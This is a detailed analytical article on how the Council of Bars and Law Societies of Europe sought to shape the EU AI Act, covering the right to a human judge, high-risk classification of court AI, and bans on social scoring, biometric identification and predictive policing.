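# The CCBE's positions on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, from the 2021 proposal to the final text

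## The CCBE, the draft law and the record of its positions

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force a little over three years later. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE), which represents lawyers through their national bars, was one of many organisations that tried to change the text during that time. Its main concern was how the use of AI by courts and police forces affects who decides a case and whether an accused person or a party to a lawsuit can contest AI's contribution to it.

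### The organisation

The CCBE's members are 58 professional bodies in 46 countries, which together represent more than a million lawyers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The bars of the 27 EU states, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland are full members. The British delegation stayed on after Brexit as an affiliate, with restrictions on EU policy matters, according to the CCBE's *How we work* page. Bars from countries negotiating to join the EU, and from the rest of the Council of Europe, can attend meetings but not vote.

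Under its statutes, revised in November 2022, the CCBE is a "consultative and intermediary body" between the bars and the EU institutions (CCBE, 2022). It has no vote on EU legislation, so it works through papers, meetings and public statements.

Practitioners from the national delegations usually draft a position in a specialist committee, and the Standing Committee then adopts it. The Standing Committee consists of the head of each delegation, the president and three vice-presidents, and meets five times a year, according to *The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE)*, by Poland's National Bar Council of Attorneys-at-Law. Each delegation casts a block of votes based roughly on its country's size, with 18 each for France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 12 for Poland and 2 for Liechtenstein. The four largest hold 72 of the 231 votes. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes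 cast, but those "setting policy frameworks and strategies" need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the delegations voting. An ordinary position paper seems to need only a simple majority. Between meetings, the president can put an urgent matter to an electronic vote if no delegation objects.

The CCBE's position paper on the proposed AI Act (the 2021 paper) went through the usual procedure. The IT Law Committee, chaired by Jiří Novák, had worked on AI for some time, and the Migration Committee contributed a demand about border technology. The Standing Committee adopted the paper in Brussels on 8 October 2021, according to the CCBE's September–October 2021 newsletter.

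### The draft law

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, as document COM(2021) 206. It chose a regulation, which applies in every member state without national implementing legislation. The duties in the draft depend on the risk posed by each use of AI.

Article 5 lists the prohibited practices. In the draft, these included social scoring by public authorities, meaning the rating of people by their behaviour or character, and, with exceptions, live remote biometric identification by police in public places. High-risk systems are lawful, but their providers must meet requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and must put the system through a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including law enforcement (point 6), migration, asylum and border control (point 7) and the administration of justice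 (point 8). Article 52 of the draft added transparency duties for certain systems, high-risk or not, so that people talking to a chatbot, for example, would know that it is a machine. The Commission proposed no specific requirements for other systems, but encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. The eucrim article *Artificial Intelligence and Digitalisation of Judicial Cooperation* notes that under the final Act, too, systems outside the regulated categories can go on the EU market without any specific rules.

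The draft then needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. The Council settled its negotiating position, called a general approach, on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its mandate on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue, a negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission to agree one text, took place the same day. Spain took over the Council presidency in July and negotiated for the governments. Negotiators met again on 24 October and set 6 December for what they hoped would be the last round, Agence Europe reported. They reached political agreement on 8 December 2023, according to the law firm Gide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. The Commission proposed a first round of amendments, the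 Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Those amendments have been in force since July 2026.

The final Act keeps the four categories and adds rules for general-purpose AI models. It also changes which systems count as high-risk, which matters a good deal for courts. In the Commission's draft, every system listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, described the alternatives under discussion that July. The Council wanted to exclude systems whose output is purely accessory to a decision. Parliament wanted providers to assess their own systems and notify an authority if they found no significant risk.

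This led to Article 6(3), which the CCBE (2025) summarised in a later consultation reply. An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, it must meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The text available to the CCBE in October 2021 contained none of these provisions.

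### The documents

The CCBE's published positions that bear on the Act run from before the proposal to after the law's adoption.

- In February 2020 the CCBE completed its considerations on the legal aspects of AI, in which, as Wahl (2020), in *CCBE Position Paper on AI*, summarised them, it already opposed any delegation of a judge's power to decide.
- In June 2020 it answered the Commission's White Paper on AI, the policy document that preceded the proposal, and pressed for requirements fitted to particular sectors and uses.
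- On 8 October 2021 it adopted the 2021 paper, its fullest commentary on the draft.
- On 23 December 2021, by the date on the CCBE's *Position Papers* page, it replied to a Commission consultation on adapting liability rules to AI.
- In March 2022 it joined Fair Trials, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and other groups in calling for a ban on predictive and profiling systems in policing and criminal justice.
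- On 25 May 2023 it issued the CCBE's statement on the use of AI in the justice system and law enforcement, which repeats the demand for a human judge.
- In a reply dated 20 September 2025, two months after the consultation's deadline, the CCBE told the Commission which uses of AI in courts and policing it considered high-risk.
- In November 2025 the CCBE (2025) included a section on AI in criminal proceedings in its contribution to the High-Level Forum on the Future of EU Criminal Justice.
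- On 27 March 2026 the CCBE (2026) commented on the Digital Omnibus, objecting among other things to weaker registration duties.

### The trilogue months

The record of the CCBE's positions during the 2023 negotiations is thin. Its list of position papers has none on the AI Act between July 2022 and February 2024. While the trilogues ran, the CCBE added papers on the transfer of criminal proceedings, parental separation, long-term residents, child protection and VAT. However, the list is incomplete. It omits the May 2023 statement, and one of its later pages has items from 2016 and 2025 side by side, so a gap in the list proves little on its own.

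The CCBE's other channels do not fill this gap in the record. On 26 June 2023, twelve days after the first trilogue, a Commission official gave lawyers an update on the draft at a webinar. The CCBE's *Artificial Intelligence and Lawyers* (2023), the webinar programme, also lists a slot on the CCBE's own AI policies. The Standing Committee met in Warsaw on 29 September and, according to the CCBE's newsletter for September and October 2023, adopted statements on the Polish legal profession and on international law, a reply on child protection, and comments on a draft convention for lawyers.

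AI appears in that newsletter only as a conference topic. The secretary-general, Simone Cuomo, gave the CCBE's views on AI in justice at a conference of the Spanish Council presidency in Madrid on 9 and 10 October. The EU's justice commissioner and the Spanish government, which was then negotiating for the Council, also attended, but the conference dealt with digital justice in general.

The CCBE also did not mark the Act's adoption. None of the five releases up to 28 March 2024 on its *Press releases* page is about it. The last of these launched a manifesto for the European elections, and AI is not among the five priorities from the manifesto that the CCBE's *Annual Report* (2025) lists. The CCBE's position papers from February 2024 to April 2025 are also on other subjects.

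Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators* summarises an open letter to the negotiators on the AI Act and the rule of law, which more than 60 organisations signed in September 2023. The signatories wanted fundamental rights impact assessments for all high-risk systems, coverage of systems used for national security, and no way for developers to exempt themselves. These demands are separate from the CCBE's own points about judges and trials, even if the CCBE signed the letter.

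The only sources for the CCBE's position during the trilogues are the 2021 paper, the 2022 joint statement and the May 2023 statement. All three predate the first trilogue, the last by twenty days. In the May 2023 statement, the CCBE called on national, European and international authorities to regulate AI in justice, but did not take up the Council's or Parliament's wording.

None of the documents cited here shows the CCBE reacting to the Article 6(3) exemption while the wording was still open. Private contact is quite possible. The CCBE's *Annual Report* for 2022 mentions that it created a post of head of public affairs that year, and its statutes allowed a quick vote if the delegations had wanted one.

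Where the final Act matches a CCBE demand, others had usually asked for the same thing, which limits what anyone can infer about the CCBE's influence. On 6 October 2021, two days before the CCBE adopted its paper, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in criminal law that called for bans on predictive policing and on AI that proposes judicial decisions. In the 2021 newsletter, Novák described Parliament's view as in line with the CCBE's.

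### One law for every sector

In its 2021 paper, the CCBE objected to the design of the law before discussing particular articles. It regretted that the Commission had not written requirements for particular sectors, uses and circumstances. It thought a horizontal law, with one set of rules for all sectors, could give the impression that AI poses no problem as long as a system meets the listed technical requirements.

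A trial can be unfair even if the court uses an AI tool that meets every requirement in the draft, with proper documentation, checked data and built-in human oversight. This happens when the parties have no chance to examine the tool's output, argue about it and object, a procedural fault that better engineering does not fix. The CCBE wanted provisions aimed at concrete risks of this kind. It also wanted the regulation to state expressly that it does not prevent further rules restricting or banning AI in the field of justice, including in criminal investigations. Such a statement mattered because, under the proposal's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the regulation explicitly authorises them to.

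The Commission had considered sector-by-sector legislation and rejected it. In the explanatory memorandum to the proposal, it compared that option with a voluntary labelling scheme, a horizontal law focused on risky uses, and a horizontal law with mandatory requirements for all AI. It chose the horizontal, risk-based law, with voluntary codes of conduct for the remaining systems. Its argument was largely about the single market. If each country wrote its own rules, providers would face a different regime in each one and people's protection would depend on where they lived, whereas common rules would give legal certainty. Limiting the heavy duties to high-risk uses would keep costs down for everyone else.

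The German Bar Association (DAV) welcomed the approach in a November 2021 paper, but thought that a simple split between high-risk and other systems left less room for the degrees of risk in between (Pingen, 2022, *DAV Position Paper on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*).

The Commission also had a partial answer to the worry about false impressions. Under Recital 41 of the proposal, classifying a system as high-risk does not indicate that its use is lawful under other EU or national law. A court would still have to respect data protection law, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and its own rules of procedure. In strict law, this meets the CCBE's point, but it gives litigants no new rights. Whether a party may see and contest an AI output would depend on national procedural rules, many of which legislators wrote without such tools in mind.

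The CCBE wanted extra rules for courts on top of the general law, so the disagreement was narrower than a choice between horizontal and sectoral regulation. Annex III already goes sector by sector, and the CCBE welcomed the listing of justice as high-risk. The difficulty is where the extra rules should come from. Letting member states add their own restrictions would expose companies selling software to courts to the patchwork of national rules that the Commission set out to prevent. Without that freedom, the bars would have to get every safeguard for trials into the Act itself. In the 2021 paper, the CCBE asked for both the freedom to add national rules and the safeguards in the Act.

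## AI in courts and the right to a human judge

The CCBE's demands on courts mainly address the risk that a judge will sign a decision software has in effect made. In its 2021 paper, the CCBE asked for a ban on automated decisions in the field of justice, and on systems that prepare decisions in a form likely to tempt a judge to adopt them uncritically. Parties would have a right to a human judge at every stage of proceedings, and human judges would bear full responsibility for every decision. If a judgment rested partly on the output of an AI tool, the judge would have to justify using the tool and explain in the judgment why the output was relevant to the case. The CCBE also wanted the proposal to define "judicial authority" and to delete a phrase about applying the law to a "concrete set of facts".

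The ban on tempting systems would be the hardest of these to turn into law, because whether a draft tempts a judge depends as much on the caseload and the time available as on the software, and the company selling the software knows neither. A practical argument for the ban is that an appeal court has little chance of telling a judgment the judge has thought through from one the judge merely signed, since the two can look the same on paper. A ban on all AI-written drafts would be easier to enforce, but it would also cover orders to pay undisputed debts, where the danger is much smaller.

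### The case for a human judge

Novák defended the right to a human judge in the CCBE's newsletter for September and October 2021, calling it a new right, or perhaps one that had always existed but that nobody had needed to define. Novák's first reason was that AI decides from past data, while the law has to respond to new situations. For example, courts now read the word "correspondence" in the European Convention on Human Rights much more broadly than the drafters did seventy years ago. The second reason, which Novák considered more important, was that judges shape the law by interpreting it, and so influence how people behave. If machines judged cases, they would end up setting moral rules for humans.

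The first reason could weaken as the technology improves, and Novák accepted that AI might one day establish facts and evaluate the law properly. The second does not depend on how well the machine performs, since it concerns who should make the rules. It is strongest for the higher courts, whose rulings develop the law, and rather weak for a speeding fine. Novák found automation less worrying in such cases, and noted that many European cities already process them with algorithms. However, the CCBE made no exception for minor cases in the 2021 paper. The better argument for including them is probably that a person must be responsible for the decision.

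In the May 2023 statement, the CCBE repeated the core of this position. Decision-making had to remain "a human-driven activity", judges had to take full responsibility, and the right to a human judge had to apply at all stages. The CCBE added that effective human oversight is a precondition of a justice system governed by the rule of law. It left out its narrower demands on the definition of judicial authority, the deletion and the reasons in the judgment. The only ban it mentioned again was the one on predictive and profiling tools in law enforcement and criminal justice.

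### The "concrete set of facts"

Point 8 of Annex III in the Commission's proposal covered AI systems meant to help a judicial authority with researching and interpreting facts and law, and with "applying the law to a concrete set of facts". Mangin's *Artificial intelligence in judicial field* quoted this wording as the proposal's definition of a high-risk use. The CCBE thought the last phrase unworkable because the facts of a case change as it proceeds, so someone would have to decide when a concrete set of facts exists and AI may be used. The CCBE also found it unclear whether "concrete" was a precondition for using AI at all. It therefore recommended deleting the phrase from the annex and from the matching Recital 40.

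Listing a use of AI in Annex III subjects it to the high-risk requirements, so removing it from the list would loosen the rules on that use. The CCBE misread the annex when it described point 8 as an exception, as if the listing gave courts permission to use these systems.

If the legislators had deleted only the phrase, a tool that researched the law and then drafted a judgment would still have been high-risk, because research was on the list. A tool that only worked out a sentence or an award of damages, from facts and rules the judge had already settled, might not have been high-risk. Its provider would then have had no duty to manage risks or design for human oversight.

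The CCBE asked for a ban in the same paper, and the paper's summary makes clear that it wanted courts not to use AI at all to apply the law to facts. The deletion would have been harmless if a ban in Article 5 had covered all such uses. But the ban the CCBE described covered only automated decisions and drafts that invite a signature, which leaves out many tools that help a judge apply the law without writing the decision. Changing facts are not a problem for classification either, because it depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and the provider must settle that before putting it on the market. No court has to identify the moment at which the facts become concrete.

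The Austrian bar (ÖRAK), a member of the CCBE, took a different approach three weeks later. Its *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag für eine Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften* (2021) welcomed the high-risk listing, kept the disputed words and proposed adding two sentences to Recital 40. One would preserve the right to a human judge, including proceedings under a human judge's sole responsibility. The other would state that assisting a court in applying the law "excludes any decision making or drafting of decisions".

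The Austrian text avoids the gap that a simple deletion would have left, but it has a similar weakness. Point 8 covers only systems that assist, so if drafting does not count as assistance, a provider could argue that a drafting tool falls outside it. The Austrian text would have worked better as a prohibition in Article 5, with point 8 unchanged.

### What the legislators adopted

In the second half of 2021, Slovenia's Council presidency suggested thresholds for how far AI must be involved in a procedure before its use counts as high-risk, Mangin reported. The presidency conceded that the degree of assistance is hard to assess, and that the small number of AI systems in courts made precise analysis even harder.

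The Council's mandate of December 2022 dropped the word "assist" from point 8. Its version covered systems used by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to interpret facts or the law and to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A provider could have argued that this wording excluded tools that only help a judge. Parliament's mandate of June 2023 kept "assist" and extended the point to administrative bodies and to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

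The final point 8(a) is closer to Parliament's version. It covers AI used to assist judicial authorities, including by others acting on their behalf, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It no longer mentions administrative bodies, but it keeps the phrase the CCBE wanted deleted.

No article of the Act sets out a right to a human judge. The closest text is Recital 61, under which AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Parliament had proposed a very similar sentence. The idea predates the CCBE's 2021 paper, which cited a Commission communication of December 2020 to the same effect. The CCBE had asked for the whole decision-making process to remain human, whereas the recital mentions only the final step.

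A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it is not binding and cannot override the article. A litigant who suspects that a judge signed an AI-written judgment without reading it could cite Recital 61 in support of a fair-trial argument under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the recital alone would not get the judgment set aside.

Article 14, on human oversight, is binding. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The requirement on automation bias comes closest to addressing the CCBE's worry about temptation, and the Commission included it in the 2021 proposal. Parliament wanted to add an explicit duty on providers to make overseers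 aware of the bias, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a working document for the second trilogue. The final list of providers' duties in Article 16 does not include this duty.

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation, and Article 14 is a good example. It ensures that the judge can reject an output. Under Article 26, the court, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it remains free to organise the work. Neither article requires the overseer to be the judge who decides the case, or requires that judge to form an independent view before reading the system's draft.

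Article 5 of the Act does not ban automated judicial decisions or systems that prepare judgments. The Act also does not require judges to explain in their judgments why they used AI. The closest provision, Article 86, gives a right to an explanation from the deployer but does not prescribe the content of judgments.

### Who is a judicial authority?

The CCBE wanted the Act to define "judicial authority" based on the case law of the EU Court of Justice. EU law on the European arrest warrant also uses the term without defining it, and the Court had repeatedly been asked to interpret it. The CCBE cited two judgments of 10 November 2016. The Swedish police had issued the warrant in *Poltorak*, and the Lithuanian justice ministry had issued the one in *Kovalkovas*. The Court ruled that neither was a judicial authority. It also held that the term must have one meaning throughout the EU, and that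 it can extend beyond judges and courts to other authorities that take part in administering justice.

The Act does not define "judicial authority". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offers the Court of Justice's judgments as guidance. The Commission interprets the term to include courts and special tribunals, but not bodies that manage the judiciary, notaries, or competition and data protection authorities. A body can also qualify for some of its functions and not for others.

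The Commission would generally place prosecutors' AI systems under point 6, law enforcement. It would also place them under point 8, but only if the prosecutors are sufficiently independent and use the system for a suitable purpose. In 2019 the Court held that German prosecutors could not issue European arrest warrants, because the executive might influence their decisions. On the same day it accepted Lithuania's prosecutor general, whose independence the constitution protects. The same software could thus fall under point 8 in one country and outside it in another. The test would be common to all countries, so this isn't quite the divergence the CCBE feared in 2021, but a company selling to prosecutors would still need to check each country's constitution.

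### The Article 6(3) filter and the September 2025 examples

Even if a system falls under point 8(a), its provider may be able to take it out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3), based on the provider's own assessment. In the European Commission's draft, this test consists only of the four conditions, with no separate assessment of whether the system poses a risk. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because Article 6(3) is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. Human review of the output does not by itself take a system out of the class.

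The Commission applies the filter to an example tool for mass claims, which extracts the facts from each claim and groups similar cases, then finds earlier decisions and proposes text for the judgment. A tool that only extracted facts and grouped cases could qualify as preparatory, but the complete tool cannot, because the Commission considers the combined effect of all the steps on the decision. Splitting the product into modules would not make it qualify.

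A system cannot be exempted from high-risk status if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate something about them, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. A police tool that scores a suspect's risk of reoffending would therefore stay high-risk even if it played only a minor role. In its September 2025 submission, the CCBE suggested that an expert's AI-assisted report on someone's health in a civil case might also count as profiling.

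In that submission, the CCBE assessed thirteen uses of AI in and around courts. It classed four as high-risk and eight as not high-risk, and was unsure about one. The Commission published its draft eight months later, and it agrees with the CCBE on most of the comparable cases.

| Use | CCBE's view, September 2025 | Commission's draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court searches for case law and legal literature | High-risk | Outside if it only retrieves sources; high-risk if it selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case |
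| A judge checks the spelling and grammar of a draft | Not high-risk | Probably outside, and exempt in any event |
| AI drafts a judgment, which the judge reviews and approves | High-risk | High-risk, with no exemption |
| A prosecutor uses AI to rank evidence for a request to a judge | High-risk, at least where prosecutors are judicial authorities | Under point 8 only if the prosecutor is independent enough; otherwise a matter for point 6 |
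| A court-appointed expert uses AI to prepare a report | High-risk | Can be high-risk, if the expert works on the court's instructions |
| A lawyer uses AI to write a court filing | Not high-risk | Outside |

The CCBE and the European Commission disagree mainly about legal research. The CCBE worried that a tool might invent citations and that a judge might rely on them. It was also concerned that a court might find sources itself and never show them to the parties, who then could not respond, perhaps in a case with no right of appeal. The Commission distinguishes between retrieving sources and reasoning about them. This distinction works for a keyword search, which finds a real judgment or nothing, but less well for a chatbot that answers a request for sources with a judgment that does not exist. The Commission would probably not exempt a chatbot that interprets what it finds, but its draft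 exempts even a database tool that summarises published decisions.

The CCBE treats lawyers' own tools much more lightly, which suits the bars it represents. Still, the wording of point 8(a) supports its position, because a lawyer acts for a client and not on behalf of the court. Lighter treatment also makes sense in principle, because the other side will see a lawyer's filing and attack its mistakes, but may never learn what the judge looked up. The CCBE's fallback argument was that preparing a complaint would in any case be exempt as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This is weaker, because writing a party's legal case is hardly either.

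The CCBE argued that no exemption could apply to the prosecutor's ranking tool, because the selection of evidence would directly influence the judge. Point 6 covers systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence, so it may apply to the tool even where prosecutors are not judicial authorities. However, a provider might say that its product ranks evidence only by relevance, which is different from reliability.

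One of the CCBE's other answers is in tension with a right to a human judge, because it does not treat a way of having AI decide a dispute as high-risk. In this case, two parties to an arbitration agree to let an AI system read their submissions and decide the outcome. They then present the result to the tribunal as a settlement, and the tribunal turns it into an award enforceable in every country party to the New York Convention. The CCBE reasoned that the tribunal itself uses no AI, and that parties may settle however they like, even by flipping a coin.

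Eight of the thirteen explanations quote the "concrete set of facts" wording that the CCBE had wanted removed, usually to show that a use falls outside point 8(a). Applying the law as enacted does not contradict that earlier position, but the phrase now helps the CCBE keep lawyers' tools out of the high-risk class.

The CCBE's position on AI-drafted judgments changed more. In 2021 it wanted to prohibit systems that prepare a decision and leave the judge only to endorse it. In 2025 it described a system that drafts judgments for a judge to review and approve, and classed it as high-risk, which means lawful subject to requirements. The 2025 consultation was about classification, so this does not prove that the CCBE had given up its call for a ban. However, it noted in its answers on police risk assessment that it had called for a prohibition, and it made no such note about courts.

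The CCBE concentrated on the quality of oversight, which it said "must be substantive and involve critical judgment". Judges need enough time and information to reach their own view, and the body using the system should have ways to check that oversight happens. The CCBE also asked the Commission to clarify how the Act relates to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A decision signed by a judge normally falls outside that article. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, however, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to an AI-drafted judgment that a judge adopts unchanged, at least in civil cases. A separate directive with a similar rule, rather than the GDPR, applies to prosecutors and criminal courts.

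The European Commission has not answered the point about substantive oversight in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which may be the wrong place to do so. According to the general part of the draft, the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems.

The European Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for the classification guidelines and published a draft on 19 May. It extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The text was still a draft on 3 September, when the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) discussed the draft's election rules. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Courts and their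 suppliers have some time to prepare, because the high-risk duties for the administration of justice now start on 2 December 2027, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes.

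## Prohibited practices, policing and border control

Article 5 of the final Act does not include the ban on automated judging that the CCBE requested, but it went further towards meeting several of the CCBE's other requests for prohibitions. In the 2021 paper, the CCBE welcomed the Commission's list of prohibited practices but thought it too narrow and full of wide exceptions, especially on social scoring and police use of biometric identification. The legislators added bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, untargeted scraping to build facial recognition databases, some biometric sorting of people and some crime prediction. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides the bans into absolute and relative ones, and most of the exceptions concern the police.

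The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The Digital Omnibus on AI added two more, which cover AI-made sexual images, apply from December 2026 and are unrelated to the CCBE's demands.

### Social scoring

The Commission proposed to ban public authorities from scoring people's trustworthiness over time based on their behaviour or personality. The ban would apply only if the score led to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that was unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The CCBE wanted both conditions removed because their wording left room to argue that the ban did not apply. It also wanted the ban to cover companies. It feared that scoring would intensify discrimination, strengthen the state's position against citizens with poor scores,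 and in some cases override the presumption of innocence.

The Council and Parliament both dropped the limit to public authorities, so the ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) also covers companies. In June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had called for a ban on all social scoring, and the CCBE cited their opinion.

Both mandates and the final text kept the two conditions. Meeting either one is enough to trigger the ban. A landlord who rejects tenants because of a score built from their social media posts probably meets the first. A bank that refuses a loan because the applicant has defaulted before probably meets neither. Deleting the conditions would have put the bank's score at risk of prohibition, although Annex III treats credit scoring as a lawful, high-risk use. The CCBE's worry is more convincing when applied to the word "disproportionate",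 because the organisation using the score decides first whether the treatment is proportionate, and a regulator may review that decision only much later.

### Biometric identification and sorting

The CCBE took two further demands from the same opinion: bans on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces and on using biometrics to sort people into groups. It also opposed any use of biometric identification until full compliance with the EU Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights could be guaranteed.

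The CCBE had two concerns about identification systems. The first was that they often make serious mistakes, which better technology could reduce. The second, which better technology could not resolve, was that accurate and widespread systems are even more dangerous because they end the anonymity on which freedom in public often depends. Even so, the CCBE asked only for a pause on identification and left room for proportionate use for an aim such as public security.

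The proposal banned only live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with three exceptions. It allowed biometric sorting, usually with a duty to inform the people concerned. The Council's mandate widened the exceptions, while Parliament's removed them all and extended the ban to live identification for any purpose. This went further than the CCBE had asked. Parliament also wanted to ban searches of recorded footage unless a judge had authorised them in connection with a specific serious crime.

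| Live identification by police | Proposal, 2021 | Council mandate, 2022 | Final Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Potential victims of any crime, including missing children | Unchanged | Victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
| Preventing a threat | Specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | Adds health and critical infrastructure; the threat need not be imminent | Imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable terrorist threat |
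| Finding suspects | 32 types of offence, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Adds other offences with a maximum of at least five years | 16 types of offence, with a maximum of at least four years |
| Urgent use without authorisation | Police can apply during or after use | Police must apply without undue delay and stop if refused | Police must apply within 24 hours, and stop and delete the results if refused |

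The Spanish presidency set out the governments' position in two notes before the last trilogues. In October 2023, the Council of the EU presented a package in which governments would accept narrower exceptions and a few new bans, while the other practices that Parliament wanted to prohibit would be classified as high-risk. The presidency called biometric categorisation an important tool for the police, for example in investigating politically motivated crime and religious hate crime, where a person's beliefs can be relevant. In November, the Council of the EU reported that member states had "very limited flexibilities" on prohibitions, and that police had to be able to go on using AI "in their vital work". Neither note gives figures on crimes solved or people wrongly identified, so their only response to the CCBE's point about errors is procedural.

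A member state must pass a law allowing live identification before its police can use it. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, although in an emergency they can start using it before registering it. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, within limits of time and place. No authority may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

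These steps protect the person on the watch list better than they protect everyone else. To find one suspect in a railway station, the system has to scan the face of everyone who walks past the camera. A judge can weigh that intrusion, but the CCBE's stronger argument was that an order naming one person still takes away everyone else's anonymity.

Article 5(1)(h) does not apply to shops or stadiums that identify visitors for their own purposes, which data protection law mainly governs. It also does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 26(10), police who search recordings for a suspect need authorisation within 48 hours at the latest, though they do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence.

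Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use a person's biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include age, sex or disability. The ban also does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The CCBE had wanted a ban on sorting people into groups of any kind.

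Parliament wanted to prohibit emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. The presidency accepted the ban only for workplaces and education, and Article 5(1)(f) follows that position, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. The police may therefore use emotion recognition on a suspect if other law permits, subject to the high-risk rules.

### Predictive policing

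The CCBE argued that crime statistics reflect police activity more than crime. If people in two districts use illegal drugs equally often, but the police search twice as many people in one of them, they will record roughly twice as many offences there. Software trained on those records will then rate residents of that district as riskier. If the police respond by sending more patrols there, the next year's figures will seem to confirm the rating.

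The CCBE also objected to judging individuals by group statistics. A risk score reflects how often people with similar characteristics have offended, and the CCBE did not consider this a substitute for assessing the person. The objection is fair, but the CCBE did not compare risk scores with the decisions of judges who rule on bail without software. Those judges also generalise from earlier cases, though a defendant can at least answer their reasoning on appeal.

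The third argument rested on the presumption of innocence. Some systems count how often the police have suspected someone, even when no conviction followed, so unproven suspicions make the next one look better founded. This argument is strongest before trial, because by sentencing or parole a court has already established guilt. The case against risk scores at those later stages depends more on bias and on the use of group statistics.

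The CCBE wanted to ban predictive policing altogether. It also wanted to ban the use of scores predicting future offending to inform decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, and more generally during prosecution and trial. It worried that listing police systems in Annex III would legitimise them.

On 1 March 2022 the CCBE took the demand further in a joint statement, *Civil Society Calls on the EU to Prohibit Predictive and Profiling AI* (2022). The first two signatories were Fair Trials, which campaigns on criminal justice, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Two days later, the Law Society Gazette's *Call for ban on use of AI systems in law enforcement* (2022) reported 41 signatories, while the copy published by the European Criminal Bar Association lists 45. The signatories also include Human Rights Watch, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Statewatch and the Irish Council for Civil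 Liberties.

The signatories asked the Council, Parliament and national governments to prohibit predictive and profiling systems in law enforcement and criminal justice under Article 5. They explicitly included predictions about places as well as people. They pointed out that a score can lead to stop and search, fines or the loss of welfare payments long before a trial, and that such systems move decisions about people's lives from courts to administrators.

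*Civil Society Calls on the EU to Prohibit Predictive and Profiling AI* makes a stronger claim about bias than the CCBE had made alone. In 2021 the CCBE wrote that several systems had proved biased. The later text says that discrimination is so ingrained in the data that "all such systems will reinforce such outcomes". This is hard to prove for every possible system, but the case for a complete ban needs a claim of this kind insofar as it relies on bias. Otherwise, regulators could test each system and allow the fair ones.

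Annex III point 6 of the Commission's draft listed individual risk assessments, profiling and the prediction of offences from profiles as high-risk, but the draft did not ban them, and the Council's mandate did not add a ban. Parliament's lead committees proposed a ban on predictions about individuals in their draft report of April 2022. Access Now's *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act* welcomed this ban but criticised the draft report for leaving out predictions about locations and groups.

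The European Parliament's mandate, adopted in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, was broader. It would have prohibited assessments of individuals or groups that predict criminal or administrative offences from profiling or personality traits, including a person's location or past criminal behaviour. The Spanish presidency replied that governments considered predictive policing important for effective police work. In the November note, the Council of the EU offered a ban only on predicting crimes by individuals "based solely on the output of that system", where this infringed fundamental or civil rights. Most predictive policing would have remained classified as high-risk.

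The final Article 5(1)(d) keeps the word "solely" but applies it to what the prediction is based on. It prohibits assessing or predicting the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. A police force therefore cannot escape the ban just by having an officer approve each score, as it might have under the presidency's wording.

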